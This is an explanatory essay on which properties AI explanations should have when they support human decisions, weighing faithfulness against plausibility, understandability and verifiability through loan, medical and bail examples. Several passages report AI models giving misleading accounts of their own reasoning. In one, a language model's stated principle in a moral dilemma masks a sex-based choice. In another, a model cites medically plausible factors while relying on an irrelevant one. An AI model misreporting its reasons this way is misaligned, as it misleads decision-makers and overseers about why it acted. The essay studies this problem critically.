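# Which Properties Should AI Explanations Have When They Support Human Decisions?

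## How explanations enter a decision, and what people ask of them

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of their work concerns decision support. Models estimate whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant will reoffend, and in many of these settings a person still makes the final decision. That person sees the model's advice and sometimes an explanation, which is information that shows why the system produced its output or why someone should accept it. Researchers have proposed many properties that such explanations should have, and they disagree about which matter most.

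### From a case to a decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) describes a procedure in which an AI makes a recommendation about a case, such as a loan application, and may attach an explanation. A person then looks at the case, the recommendation and any explanation, and decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the human in this arrangement as a judge and the AI as an adviser.

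The judge and the adviser often have different information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy, who has a model's risk score but can also observe things about the patient that were not inputs to the model. A loan officer who has interviewed an applicant is in a similar position.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a reason becomes an explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. It need not be strictly true, but it must at least approximate the truth. A bank that tells a refused applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" has given a reason but not an explanation, which they compare to telling a child "because I said so".

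That last condition raises an old ambiguity about what an explanation is. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the information that passes from the model to the user, which suggests an account of the model. In *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI instead defines it as a well-founded argument that the conclusion is valid, whether or not the model reached it that way. Giving up accuracy about the model will seem odd under the first definition but may be acceptable under the second.

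### What an explanation looks like

In an invented case, a woman applies for a loan. The bank's model processes her income, savings, debts, length of credit history and postcode, and recommends refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision. The examples below show what the officer might see under each of the main kinds of explanation.

| Kind | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Scores for each input's push towards refusal: credit history +0.31, savings +0.08, income −0.05 |
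| Similar example | The file of an earlier applicant with nearly the same income, debts and history, for whom the model also recommended refusal |
| Counterfactual | "With four years of credit history instead of one, the model would have recommended approval." |
| Written rationale | "One year of credit history gives little evidence that the applicant repays on time." |
| Self-explanation | A sentence from the language model that gave the advice: "I recommended refusal mainly because the credit history is short." |

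A feature attribution scores each part of the input for its influence on the output, so a model with twenty inputs yields twenty scores. For text, the scores usually appear as highlighted words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to compute them. One is to delete or mask an input and measure how much the output changes. Another is to calculate the gradient, which is the output's rate of change as the input varies slightly. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one on inputs similar to the case being explained. SHAP, probably the best-known method, uses a formula from game theory to average an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. One score per input can miss interactions, for instance if low savings count against people only when they also have a short credit history.

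Explanations by example are simpler to build. Guo and colleagues pick the nearest case where the model made the same prediction, or the nearest where it made a different one.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the counterfactual explanation with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one on £45,000. Ideally, such an explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. It does not have to describe the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of variables. A decision usually has several counterfactuals, and the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because some facts about a person are hard or impossible to change.

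Written rationales are free-text explanations. They can come from a separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this favours convincing text and doesn't guarantee that the text reflects how the model works. In a self-explanation, the language model that gave the answer also explains it. A common form is chain-of-thought, where the model writes out steps before its answer. Some systems instead offer a small set of rules or a decision tree that imitates the larger model.

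### One refusal, several properties

Suppose the postcode caused the refusal, but the explanation cites the applicant's short credit history. The applicant does have a short history, and the officer has seen such loans go bad, so the officer believes the explanation at once. The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. But it lacks faithfulness, which many researchers prefer to call fidelity, because it doesn't accurately reflect what made the model produce its output. The officer misses the chance to see that the model marks applicants down for where they live. The applicant may spend three years building up a credit record and then be refused again for the same reason.

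Suppose the bank instead gives the officer the same model's complete formula, with several thousand coefficients, including the postcode terms. This explanation is completely faithful, but it is too complex to read between two appointments. Complexity is how much an explanation asks the reader to take in, and its opposite is compactness. Subhash and colleagues define complexity by mental effort, though they find that the formulas in use measure size in one way or another. Size and effort don't always match. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that recommends a change of medication dose and supports it with three scores: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. The list is short, but a practitioner learns little from it about why the change makes clinical sense.

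In another version, the officer reads a simple, true sentence saying that the postcode contributed most to the recommendation. The officer fully understands it but still cannot tell whether this woman would repay. The explanation scores low on verifiability, the extent to which an explanation lets a person check that the AI's advice is correct. Better wording would not help much, because repayment lies in the future and depends partly on events that no data records. The officer might well overrule the model because the bank forbids lending by postcode. That would be a sound objection to the model's use of the postcode, but it would not show that the prediction was wrong.

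An explanation can also be checkable and unfaithful. Say the bank has a firm rule against lending to anyone who earns under £20,000, and the explanation points to a payslip that shows £18,000. The officer opens the file and confirms in a minute that refusal is correct under the rule, even if the model actually based its answer on the postcode. Fok considers such explanations hard to produce but possible, and compares them to the justifications people work out after reaching an answer by intuition.

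Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs using its explanations. An officer who has read fifty explanations about credit history will expect the model to treat two applicants with equal histories alike. That prediction may be wrong if the applicants live in different postcodes, because the model may also be using postcode. Failed predictions like this often reveal unfaithful explanations, although a person can also learn to predict a model from patterns in its outputs without knowing what drives them.

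Robustness, or stability, is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. People tend to take it for granted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the target can do no harm. She may also assume that applicants much like her would receive much the same advice, which is robustness in the sense used here. The bank's advice is a counterfactual, a fact about two points in the data, and it guarantees none of this. If the model is irregular, all of these assumptions can fail while the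 counterfactual remains correct. If the model's own decisions vary sharply between similar people, a faithful explanation will vary too, so a lack of robustness is not always the fault of the explanation method.

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a dozen such qualities in plain words for a survey. One is actionability, or how far an explanation helps a person decide what to do, which depends on who is asking. If the explanation is "Your postcode counted against you", the applicant can do little except move house, but the officer can immediately send the case for review.

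Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Subhash and colleagues found that some papers use "robustness" for what others call "stability" or even "fidelity", and that the same name can refer to different formulas. In a talk in the Dagstuhl report, the philosopher Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications.

### Properties, outcomes and feelings

Everything defined so far is a quality of the explanation itself. Whether the officer makes a better decision is an outcome, which also depends on the officer, the model and the task. Sun doesn't separate the two, and lists "utility", meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a dimension of explanation quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. Subhash and colleagues, by contrast, use the word "property" only for the explanation, to avoid confusing it with the effect on the user's task.

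The simplest outcome is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. A more demanding standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. If the officer alone judges 70 of 100 applications correctly, the model alone 80, and the two together 77, the pair does better than the officer but doesn't meet this standard, because always following the model would give 80.

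Appropriate reliance is usually defined by the person's behaviour: accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Fok objects to this definition with the example of two identical loan applications for which the model gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays, so following the advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok would prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the AI wherever it can be expected to do better than they would.

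Good reliance does not guarantee good decisions, either. Fok imagines two people who sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let them spot every correct answer. Both accept the correct answers and solve the rest themselves. One improves from 80% accuracy alone to 82% with the AI, and the other from 50% to 55%. Stumpf and colleagues mention a practical difficulty in lending, where a bank cannot score its refusals because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

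Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is observable behaviour. An officer may distrust the model and follow it anyway because the job leaves little choice. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Measures of satisfaction with an explanation do not show this either, nor do measures of the sense of having understood it, which Stumpf and colleagues separate from actual understanding. On a questionnaire, the officer would rate the story about the short credit history highly and report a clear grasp of the model, despite misunderstanding how it reached its decision.

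### Three ways to test an explanation

Researchers came to use the properties of explanations as proxies for outcomes largely because properties are cheaper to evaluate. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, each cheaper and further from practice than the one before.

At the top level of evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide on actual applications with and without explanations, and researchers would check whether the officers caught more errors or discriminated less when they had explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these explanations compared with ones written by humans. Such experiments are slow and take up skilled people's time.

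One level down, people do a simplified task that requires no special training. They might choose the better of two explanations, or say what change to the input would alter the model's output. In what Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This is the usual test of simulatability.

The lowest level of evaluation involves no people. Researchers use a formula as a proxy for quality, for example a count of the features in the explanation, and look for the method that scores best. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or measure, though they also allowed it when methods were immature or human experiments would be unethical.

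Only evaluations at the top level measure the outcome that decision support is meant to improve. Evaluations at the lower levels measure properties, and researchers have to show that those properties predict the outcome. Doshi-Velez and Kim said it was an open problem which stand-ins are best for which real applications. They imagined a large table with a row for every real task and a column for every method, which researchers could use to work out which qualities matter. They acknowledged that filling it in would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. In 2025, Guo and colleagues still found that researchers commonly judged explanations by properties only weakly tied to their practical purposes.

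Without that table, designers have to use incomplete evidence to choose which properties should come first. Stumpf and colleagues consider it rarely feasible to optimise for all criteria at once, and the bank's several thousand coefficients show one reason why.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for faithfulness because people who mistake a convincing but false account for the model's real reasoning can come to serious harm. Meske and colleagues want explanations for practitioners to answer "Why does this make sense?" before "How did the algorithm decide?". Fok holds that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the advice. Guo and colleagues would value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task, whatever its other properties. Liao and colleagues would rank the properties of explanations according to the task, since an engineer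 repairing a model and a layperson taking its advice need different things.

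## The case for putting faithfulness first

The argument for ranking faithfulness above every other property has four steps.

1. Anyone who explains a model's output asserts why the model produced it.
2. The person who receives the explanation acts on that assertion.
3. If the assertion is false, it misdirects the action.
4. An explanation should therefore be true to the model before its other properties count for anything.

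Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) say in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most uses of explanations require faithfulness, and they give two examples of how unfaithful explanations mislead people. A clinician may consult an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an unfaithful one can lead the clinician to rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. An unfaithful explanation can also lead a developer who wants to know why a model made an error to fix the wrong thing.

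The conclusion is stronger than the first three steps support. They show that false explanations do harm, but not that faithful ones do much good. The bank's formula with several thousand coefficients was completely faithful and of no use to the loan officer. Ranking faithfulness first requires another premise, that the other properties are only worth having in a true explanation. That seems right for at least some of them. Clear and convincing wording makes people more likely to act on what they read, so it makes a false explanation more harmful.

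### Why a convincing falsehood may be the worst case

Jacovi and Goldberg took the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility from earlier work. They complained that most papers didn't name the property being tested and that some confused the two.

Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario", because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences and the judge doesn't know the model's inner workings. A convincing explanation doesn't give the judge the grounds for suspicion that an odd one would.

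They concluded that researchers should keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-written ones doesn't help either, because those reflect how the model should have reasoned, while a faithful explanation must also reflect its mistakes. They also wanted researchers to test models advertised as "inherently interpretable" as strictly as any others.

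Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested a situation close to the judge's. They built a model for bail decisions from readable if-then rules, some of which used race and gender. They then wrote an explanation of the model that omitted both and mentioned more acceptable factors, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules.

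The trick works because other facts about a defendant correlate with race, so an explanation can reproduce the model's outputs without using the same features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches every output can mislead. Many researchers measure this match and call it "fidelity", but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The experiment shows that the worst case can happen, but not how often. The experimenters designed the explanation to mislead and measured trust instead of bail decisions.

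### How much faithfulness is enough

Jacovi and Goldberg did not think anyone would achieve perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Critics can always look for such an input and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found this unproductive and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. It might also be faithful enough on some inputs, and could be used only for those. They left others to work out how to measure degrees of faithfulness, which has proved difficult.

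Under their proposal, "faithfulness first" has to mean that an explanation must be faithful enough before other properties are considered, and somebody must decide how much is enough. If it meant as much faithfulness as possible, the explanation with the several thousand coefficients would be the best one. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to be able to call a method "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". Nobody can apply that standard without knowing what the explanation is for, so even the strictest-sounding position depends partly on how the explanation will be used.

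### Faithful explanations that people misread

Later the same year, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that faithfulness was not sufficient either. They studied models in which a selector highlights some of the words in a text and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers call the highlights faithful because they are the predictor's only input.

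In one hypothetical example, the writer of a review of a film about the history of Iran was disappointed only that it was so short, but a model labels the review negative. It does so because the word "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews. The model's selector, which chooses the words to highlight, has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving such a reason. It may therefore highlight "disappointed" whenever "Iran" has already led it to a negative label. The predictor, which assigns the final label, does see only "disappointed". But the reader concludes that the model made an innocent mistake about that word, when it labelled the review negative for mentioning a country.

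A highlight can also carry information in a form that no reader would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's output from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a set of news articles with four topics, it guessed right 35% to 42% of the time for the three models tested, compared with 25% by chance. They note that this shows only that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the positions, not that they did.

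Jacovi and Goldberg base their diagnosis on social psychology. When people explain behaviour, including a machine's, they look for intentions as well as causes. Someone who sees a few highlighted words may assume that the model summarised the text before judging it. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation's faithfulness "aligned" if the model's process fits the intentions that people read into it. They ask designers to work out what readers will assume and then build the model so that the assumption is correct.

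In their own design, the model classifies the full text first, then selects some words and checks that they alone lead to the same answer. A reader who takes the highlight as evidence in favour of the answer will be right. The limitation is that the highlight may not cover everything the model used. "Disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had determined the answer, so a reader looking for improper reasons might still miss one.

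### Where the argument is strongest

The argument works best when someone asks about the model itself, for instance whether it uses a forbidden factor. Credit law provides the clearest example. A US lender that refuses an application must give its principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how a factor, such as the age of their car, relates to creditworthiness. Here the regulator has explicitly put truth above plausibility, although it also warns that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

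Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement partly to efforts to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers expected that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, but the requirement can't have that effect if a lender may cite something innocuous when the real reason was a protected characteristic. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, although the CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and a 2026 rule removed the test for discriminatory effects from the regulation.

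People who want to contest a decision also need the true reason for it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form that would let them understand and challenge the decision. It said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

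Faithfulness also matters to auditors and developers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that a language model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful account of how it got there. This may disappoint a user who only wants the right answer, but it shows an auditor how the model went wrong, which is what the audit was meant to find.

Faithful explanations can also become more useful over time. An officer who sees hundreds of recommendations can learn what drives the model and when to distrust it, provided its explanations help predict its behaviour in other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers do this. An observer saw a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its answer about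 a similar case, with and without the model's explanation. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors.

They also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who used them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. The observers were language models, so it is unclear how much a loan officer would learn from the same explanations.

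### VERDICT: a system that must act on its stated reasons

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (Zhou et al., 2026) presents VERDICT, a system designed from the start to be faithful, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model first translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into logical formulas. Where the record lacks information, written policies supply a default if they can, and the system lists any other assumptions it had to make. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, then makes the decision. The patient is eligible if the criteria are compatible with the recorded facts and defaults.

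A second solver looks for the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision. Zhou and colleagues call these the pivotal conditions, and they call a system self-faithful if changing its stated pivotal conditions always changes its decision. Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer and the system gives this as its reason for rejecting someone. If the patient's cancer progresses to stage IV, a self-faithful system must accept them.

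Zhou and colleagues prove that VERDICT always has this property with respect to its formal representation. In a sense this follows from the definition of a pivotal condition, but VERDICT's solver does prevent a failure that is possible in an ordinary language model, which can name a condition as decisive and then ignore it. The theorem does not cover the translation from text into formulas, so if the language model misreads the patient's record, the system will reason correctly from a false fact. In an audit, translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions. Self-faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a complete list of reasons. An eligible patient may satisfy ten criteria, any one of which would have ruled the patient out if it had failed, and the system can meet the requirement by naming just one.

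To test the whole system, the researchers rewrote the records of rejected patients to remove the stated obstacles, then ran the system again. VERDICT reversed its decision in 84.3% of the cases that an automated check accepted as valid. The best of the ordinary language-model systems did so in 65.0%, and the worst in 26.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute VERDICT's failures mainly to errors in rewriting or rereading the records.

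This comparison is less certain than it looks. A clinician checked a sample of the rewritten records and found only 7 of VERDICT's 15 valid. The corrected estimate is 80.9% for VERDICT (95% interval 56% to 95%) and 72.7% for the best competitor (interval 65% to 82%). The researchers also tested only patients whom the systems had initially rejected.

Faithfulness did not seem to make VERDICT's rationales less readable. A clinician who compared rationales without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one competitor, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against another. However, Zhou and colleagues worry that reviewers may trust a formal derivation because it looks authoritative and check the extracted evidence less carefully, even though most of the remaining errors arise before the solver runs.

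### Does the decision-maker always need the model's reasons?

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they follow the advice more often when it is correct and make better decisions. Yet the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to warn researchers against inferring faithfulness from users' performance. But it also complicates the case for putting faithfulness first, because it shows that an unfaithful explanation doesn't always misdirect the person who acts on it.

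A defender of faithfulness can reasonably reply that whoever built such a system would already know when the model was wrong and could simply tell the user. The highlights are in effect a hidden confidence score, and showing the score openly would serve the same purpose without deceiving the user.

Explanations that give reasons about the case, not the model, are a more serious challenge. The payslip in the earlier example proved that refusal was correct under the bank's income rule, whatever the model had relied on. If the bank presents the payslip as evidence about the applicant, it claims nothing about the model, and the argument for faithfulness fails at its first step. The evidence must still be true of the applicant. Meske and colleagues similarly require explanations written by generative AI to be true of the thing they explain, not of the internal computation of the model that wrote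 them. Fok goes further and doubts that faithfulness matters much to someone making a single decision.

US credit rules don't always require a refusal notice to give the model's reasons. If an application passes the automated score and a person then refuses it on their own judgement, the notice must give the factors that person reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the application, the notice must give reasons from both the score and the person's review. An officer's decision made with AI advice arguably resembles the second case, where the model's reasons are only part of the explanation.

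There are two reasons not to dismiss faithfulness too quickly. First, a loan officer often can't settle a case by checking a document such as a payslip, and how much weight the model's advice deserves may then depend on what the model based it on. Second, people may mistake evidence about the applicant for the model's reasons. If a sentence about a short credit history appears under a recommendation to refuse, the officer will probably take it as the model's reason, just as readers of highlighted text assume intentions that the model doesn't have. Labelling the sentence "evidence about this applicant" might prevent this, but only experiments with users could show whether it does.

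## The case for explanations that make sense to people, and the danger of rewarding plausibility

The bank's complete formula described the model accurately but didn't help the loan officer. Evidence about the applicant would have been just as useless if the officer couldn't understand it. An explanation that nobody understands doesn't help anyone catch an error or contest a refusal, and it can do harm. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that when explanations are too complex, or don't fit how people think about a problem, people may reject AI advice that would have helped them.

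### How people explain things to one another

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things in everyday life, and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

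Explanations are contrastive because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller imagines a system that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. If the user asks why it labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, a good answer would mention the eyes, because both insects have six legs. Contrastive questions are also often easier to answer because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, the explainer only has to know how the two cases differ, not every cause of the outcome.

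People also select only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. Psychologists have run experiments with a short story about a fatal car crash that contains more than 30 causes, but people asked to explain the crash pick one or two. They tend to choose whatever was abnormal. Most people would say the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, not because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch.

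Finally, explaining is social. The explainer takes account of what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask follow-up questions. In Miller's example, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system didn't choose that label. The system replies that it only classifies arthropods. A designer writing one fixed explanation in advance would probably not have thought to include this.

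Some of Miller's findings describe biases. In one experiment, participants read about a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. They preferred a single explanation, that she was pregnant, to a combination of three unrelated causes. In a later study of similar problems, participants who had figures showing that the combination was more likely still tended to prefer the single cause, though less strongly. Miller nevertheless suggests that if the goal is to create trust, designers should give simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs at least as much weight as likelihood. This goes well beyond making explanations easy to follow. An explanation may cohere with someone's beliefs only because it leaves out whatever would challenge them.

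### Do contrastive and selective explanations suit everyone?

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people actually prefer the kinds of explanation that Miller's survey favours. They analysed answers from 698 US adults. Each read one of six scenarios about an automated decision: a refused loan, a warning about a heart condition, a medical all-clear, a late arrival time from a driving app, or a welcome or unwelcome set of film recommendations. Participants then ranked six explanations of the decision:

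- a complete list of the causes
- a counterfactual, such as the income that would have secured the loan
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite outcome
- a contrast with the participant's own past, when the outcome was different
- a full comparison with a similar person who got the same outcome
- a brief comparison of the same kind

Overall, the complete explanation came first and the brief comparison with a similar person came last on every measure, including understandability, usefulness and trust. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation, but still felt that it helped them most to understand the decision.

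The results varied by scenario. For the refused loan, people liked the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant best. In the driving scenario, the contrast with earlier trips did about as well as the complete explanation. In the heart scenario, the contrast with another user did too.

Responses also varied with personal traits. Participants with more education found the complete explanation easier to understand, while those who felt less able to make sense of the information found the brief comparison with a similar person more useful. Younger people were more likely to avoid decisions, and people who tended to avoid decisions felt less able to make sense of the information. High stakes made participants keener to look into a decision, but medical scenarios made them feel less able to do so. Most effects of age, sex, education and decision-making style were small, with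 standardised coefficients of about 0.2 or less. The strongest predictor of a high ranking was whether people felt the explanation helped them understand.

In their written comments, 13 participants disliked comparisons of any kind and 14 disliked being compared with other people, but 17 liked being compared with people similar to themselves. Some objected to any mention of demographic details, which they associated with profiling.

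These results limit Miller's conclusions but don't refute them. All three contrastive explanations were short, so we can't tell whether people disliked the contrast or just wanted more information. Participants also imagined receiving a decision rather than making one with AI advice, and nobody tested whether they understood the explanations they called understandable. Miller describes an experiment with a song recommender that did test understanding. There too, explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the system worked, although people found them less worth the effort.

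More worryingly, when participants in Ahn and colleagues' study gave reasons for their rankings, 135 of them pointed to particular facts in the explanations, often ones they already considered important. One person in the loan scenario wrote that unemployment was the most critical problem and that "there is no other reason that matters". Such comments were more common about loans and films than about medicine, where participants knew less. Participants could not tell whether the factor they approved of had driven the decision.

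### The proposal for Explanatory AI

Meske and colleagues propose "Explanatory AI", in which generative AI explains a recommendation in the terms of the user's profession, adapts to the user's expertise and language, answers follow-up questions and reveals detail in stages. They based the proposal partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted explanations tied to the patient in front of them and never asked how the algorithm worked. Six nursing staff are too few to establish what practitioners in general want, and the researchers didn't test their mock-ups of the design with users.

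According to their field notes, some staff felt more confident after a "short and confident explanation" even when they didn't fully understand the system's logic. Meske and colleagues guard against this by listing five separate criteria for a good explanation.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does it make sense to the user? |
| Fidelity | Does it match the model, or the sources, that it claims to represent? |
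| Truthfulness | Is it factually correct? |
| Domain validity | Does it agree with accepted professional knowledge? |
| Actionability | Does it support a responsible, informed decision? |

Here "plausibility" lies somewhere between being understandable and being convincing. Meske and colleagues don't make it a precondition, because people can understand an explanation and still find it implausible at first if it challenges what they believe. Plausibility also can't make up for a failure of fidelity, truthfulness or domain validity.

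Designers may simplify by leaving things out, but they may never assert a reason that the model or source doesn't support. As the stakes rise, they may omit less and must check more strictly, and the system should by default withhold any explanation it can't verify. This rule would stop the bank from presenting a short credit history as the model's reason if the model hadn't used it. The rule does less to stop the bank from mentioning only credit history when the model also used postcode. Meske and colleagues let domain experts and the organisation using the system decide which factors must always appear, and the bank, as that organisation, might prefer not to mention postcodes.

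### Understandable, agreeable or convincing

Researchers often conflate how easy an explanation is to understand, how well it agrees with what the reader already believes, and how convincing it is. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, defines plausibility as alignment with human expectations and recommends it because it helps people interpret and accept explanations. But people can interpret an explanation correctly and still have good reason not to accept it.

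*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the difference with a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the white blood cell count and serotonin level, which fit medical knowledge, but the model actually relied on something irrelevant, such as the day of the week of the appointment. The first row of the table gives this explanation, and the other two rows are invented alternatives.

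| What the physician reads | Easy to understand? | Agrees with medical knowledge? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is high because of the white blood cell count and serotonin level." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The risk is high because the appointment is on a Friday." | Yes | No | No |
| "A signature across 3,000 latent features, validated on 40,000 patients, indicates high risk." | No | Hard to tell | Quite possibly |

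A developer who rewards explanations for agreeing with medical knowledge, or for persuading more physicians, will choose the first explanation, which is false. The second would protect the patient, because any physician would see that Fridays don't cause epilepsy and would disregard the prediction. If the developer rewards only ease of understanding, the first two explanations score equally, and the developer can use a separate test of faithfulness to choose between them.

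Understandability is a safe goal in the limited sense that pursuing it doesn't favour falsehoods people like. Developers still have to measure it by what people have learned from an explanation. If developers instead ask whether people feel they understand, they may reward the confidence that the nursing staff got from short, assured answers. Even real clarity can mislead, since Meske and colleagues cite research in which people read more into easily understood visual formats than was there.

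### What happens when developers reward plausibility

Jin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that developers shouldn't use plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods at all. Developers usually measure plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with a human one. On a brain scan, for instance, they might calculate how much of the highlighted area falls inside the tumour that doctors have outlined. Jin and colleagues cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with quantitative evaluations measured plausibility, making it the most commonly measured quality.

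They argue that rewarding plausibility fails to deliver understanding, transparency or trust. Their objection goes beyond the risk that a plausible explanation may be false, because they assume for the sake of argument that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

To distinguish understanding from plausibility, they describe a model that recognises a bee in a photograph. A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model, highlights the flower instead of the bee. This is implausible and may confuse viewers. If developers add a caption saying that the model relied on the flower, viewers understand immediately, though the explanation is no more plausible than before. Explanations can therefore be understandable without being plausible, and developers who reward only plausibility have little reason to add such a caption.

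This part of the argument seems right, but Jin and colleagues claim too much when they also say that plausible features are sufficient for understanding. A heatmap over the bee's body doesn't show whether the model used the wings, the stripes or the overall shape. They acknowledge that some ambiguity remains, and viewers may resolve it by supplying their own reasons.

Jin and colleagues define transparency as how faithfully an explanation reveals the model's workings. Developers calculate plausibility by comparing the explanation with a human one, and faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Jin and colleagues argue that, for any given explanation, neither score provides information about the other, so plausibility can't indicate transparency. Their formal argument doesn't fully prove this, because the two scores could rise and fall together over many explanations if the model reasoned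 much as people do. But developers can't assume that it does, because they are trying to find out how it reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that models sometimes rely on patterns that people don't use, such as textures. Plausibility measures then give a low score to an explanation that reports this correctly.

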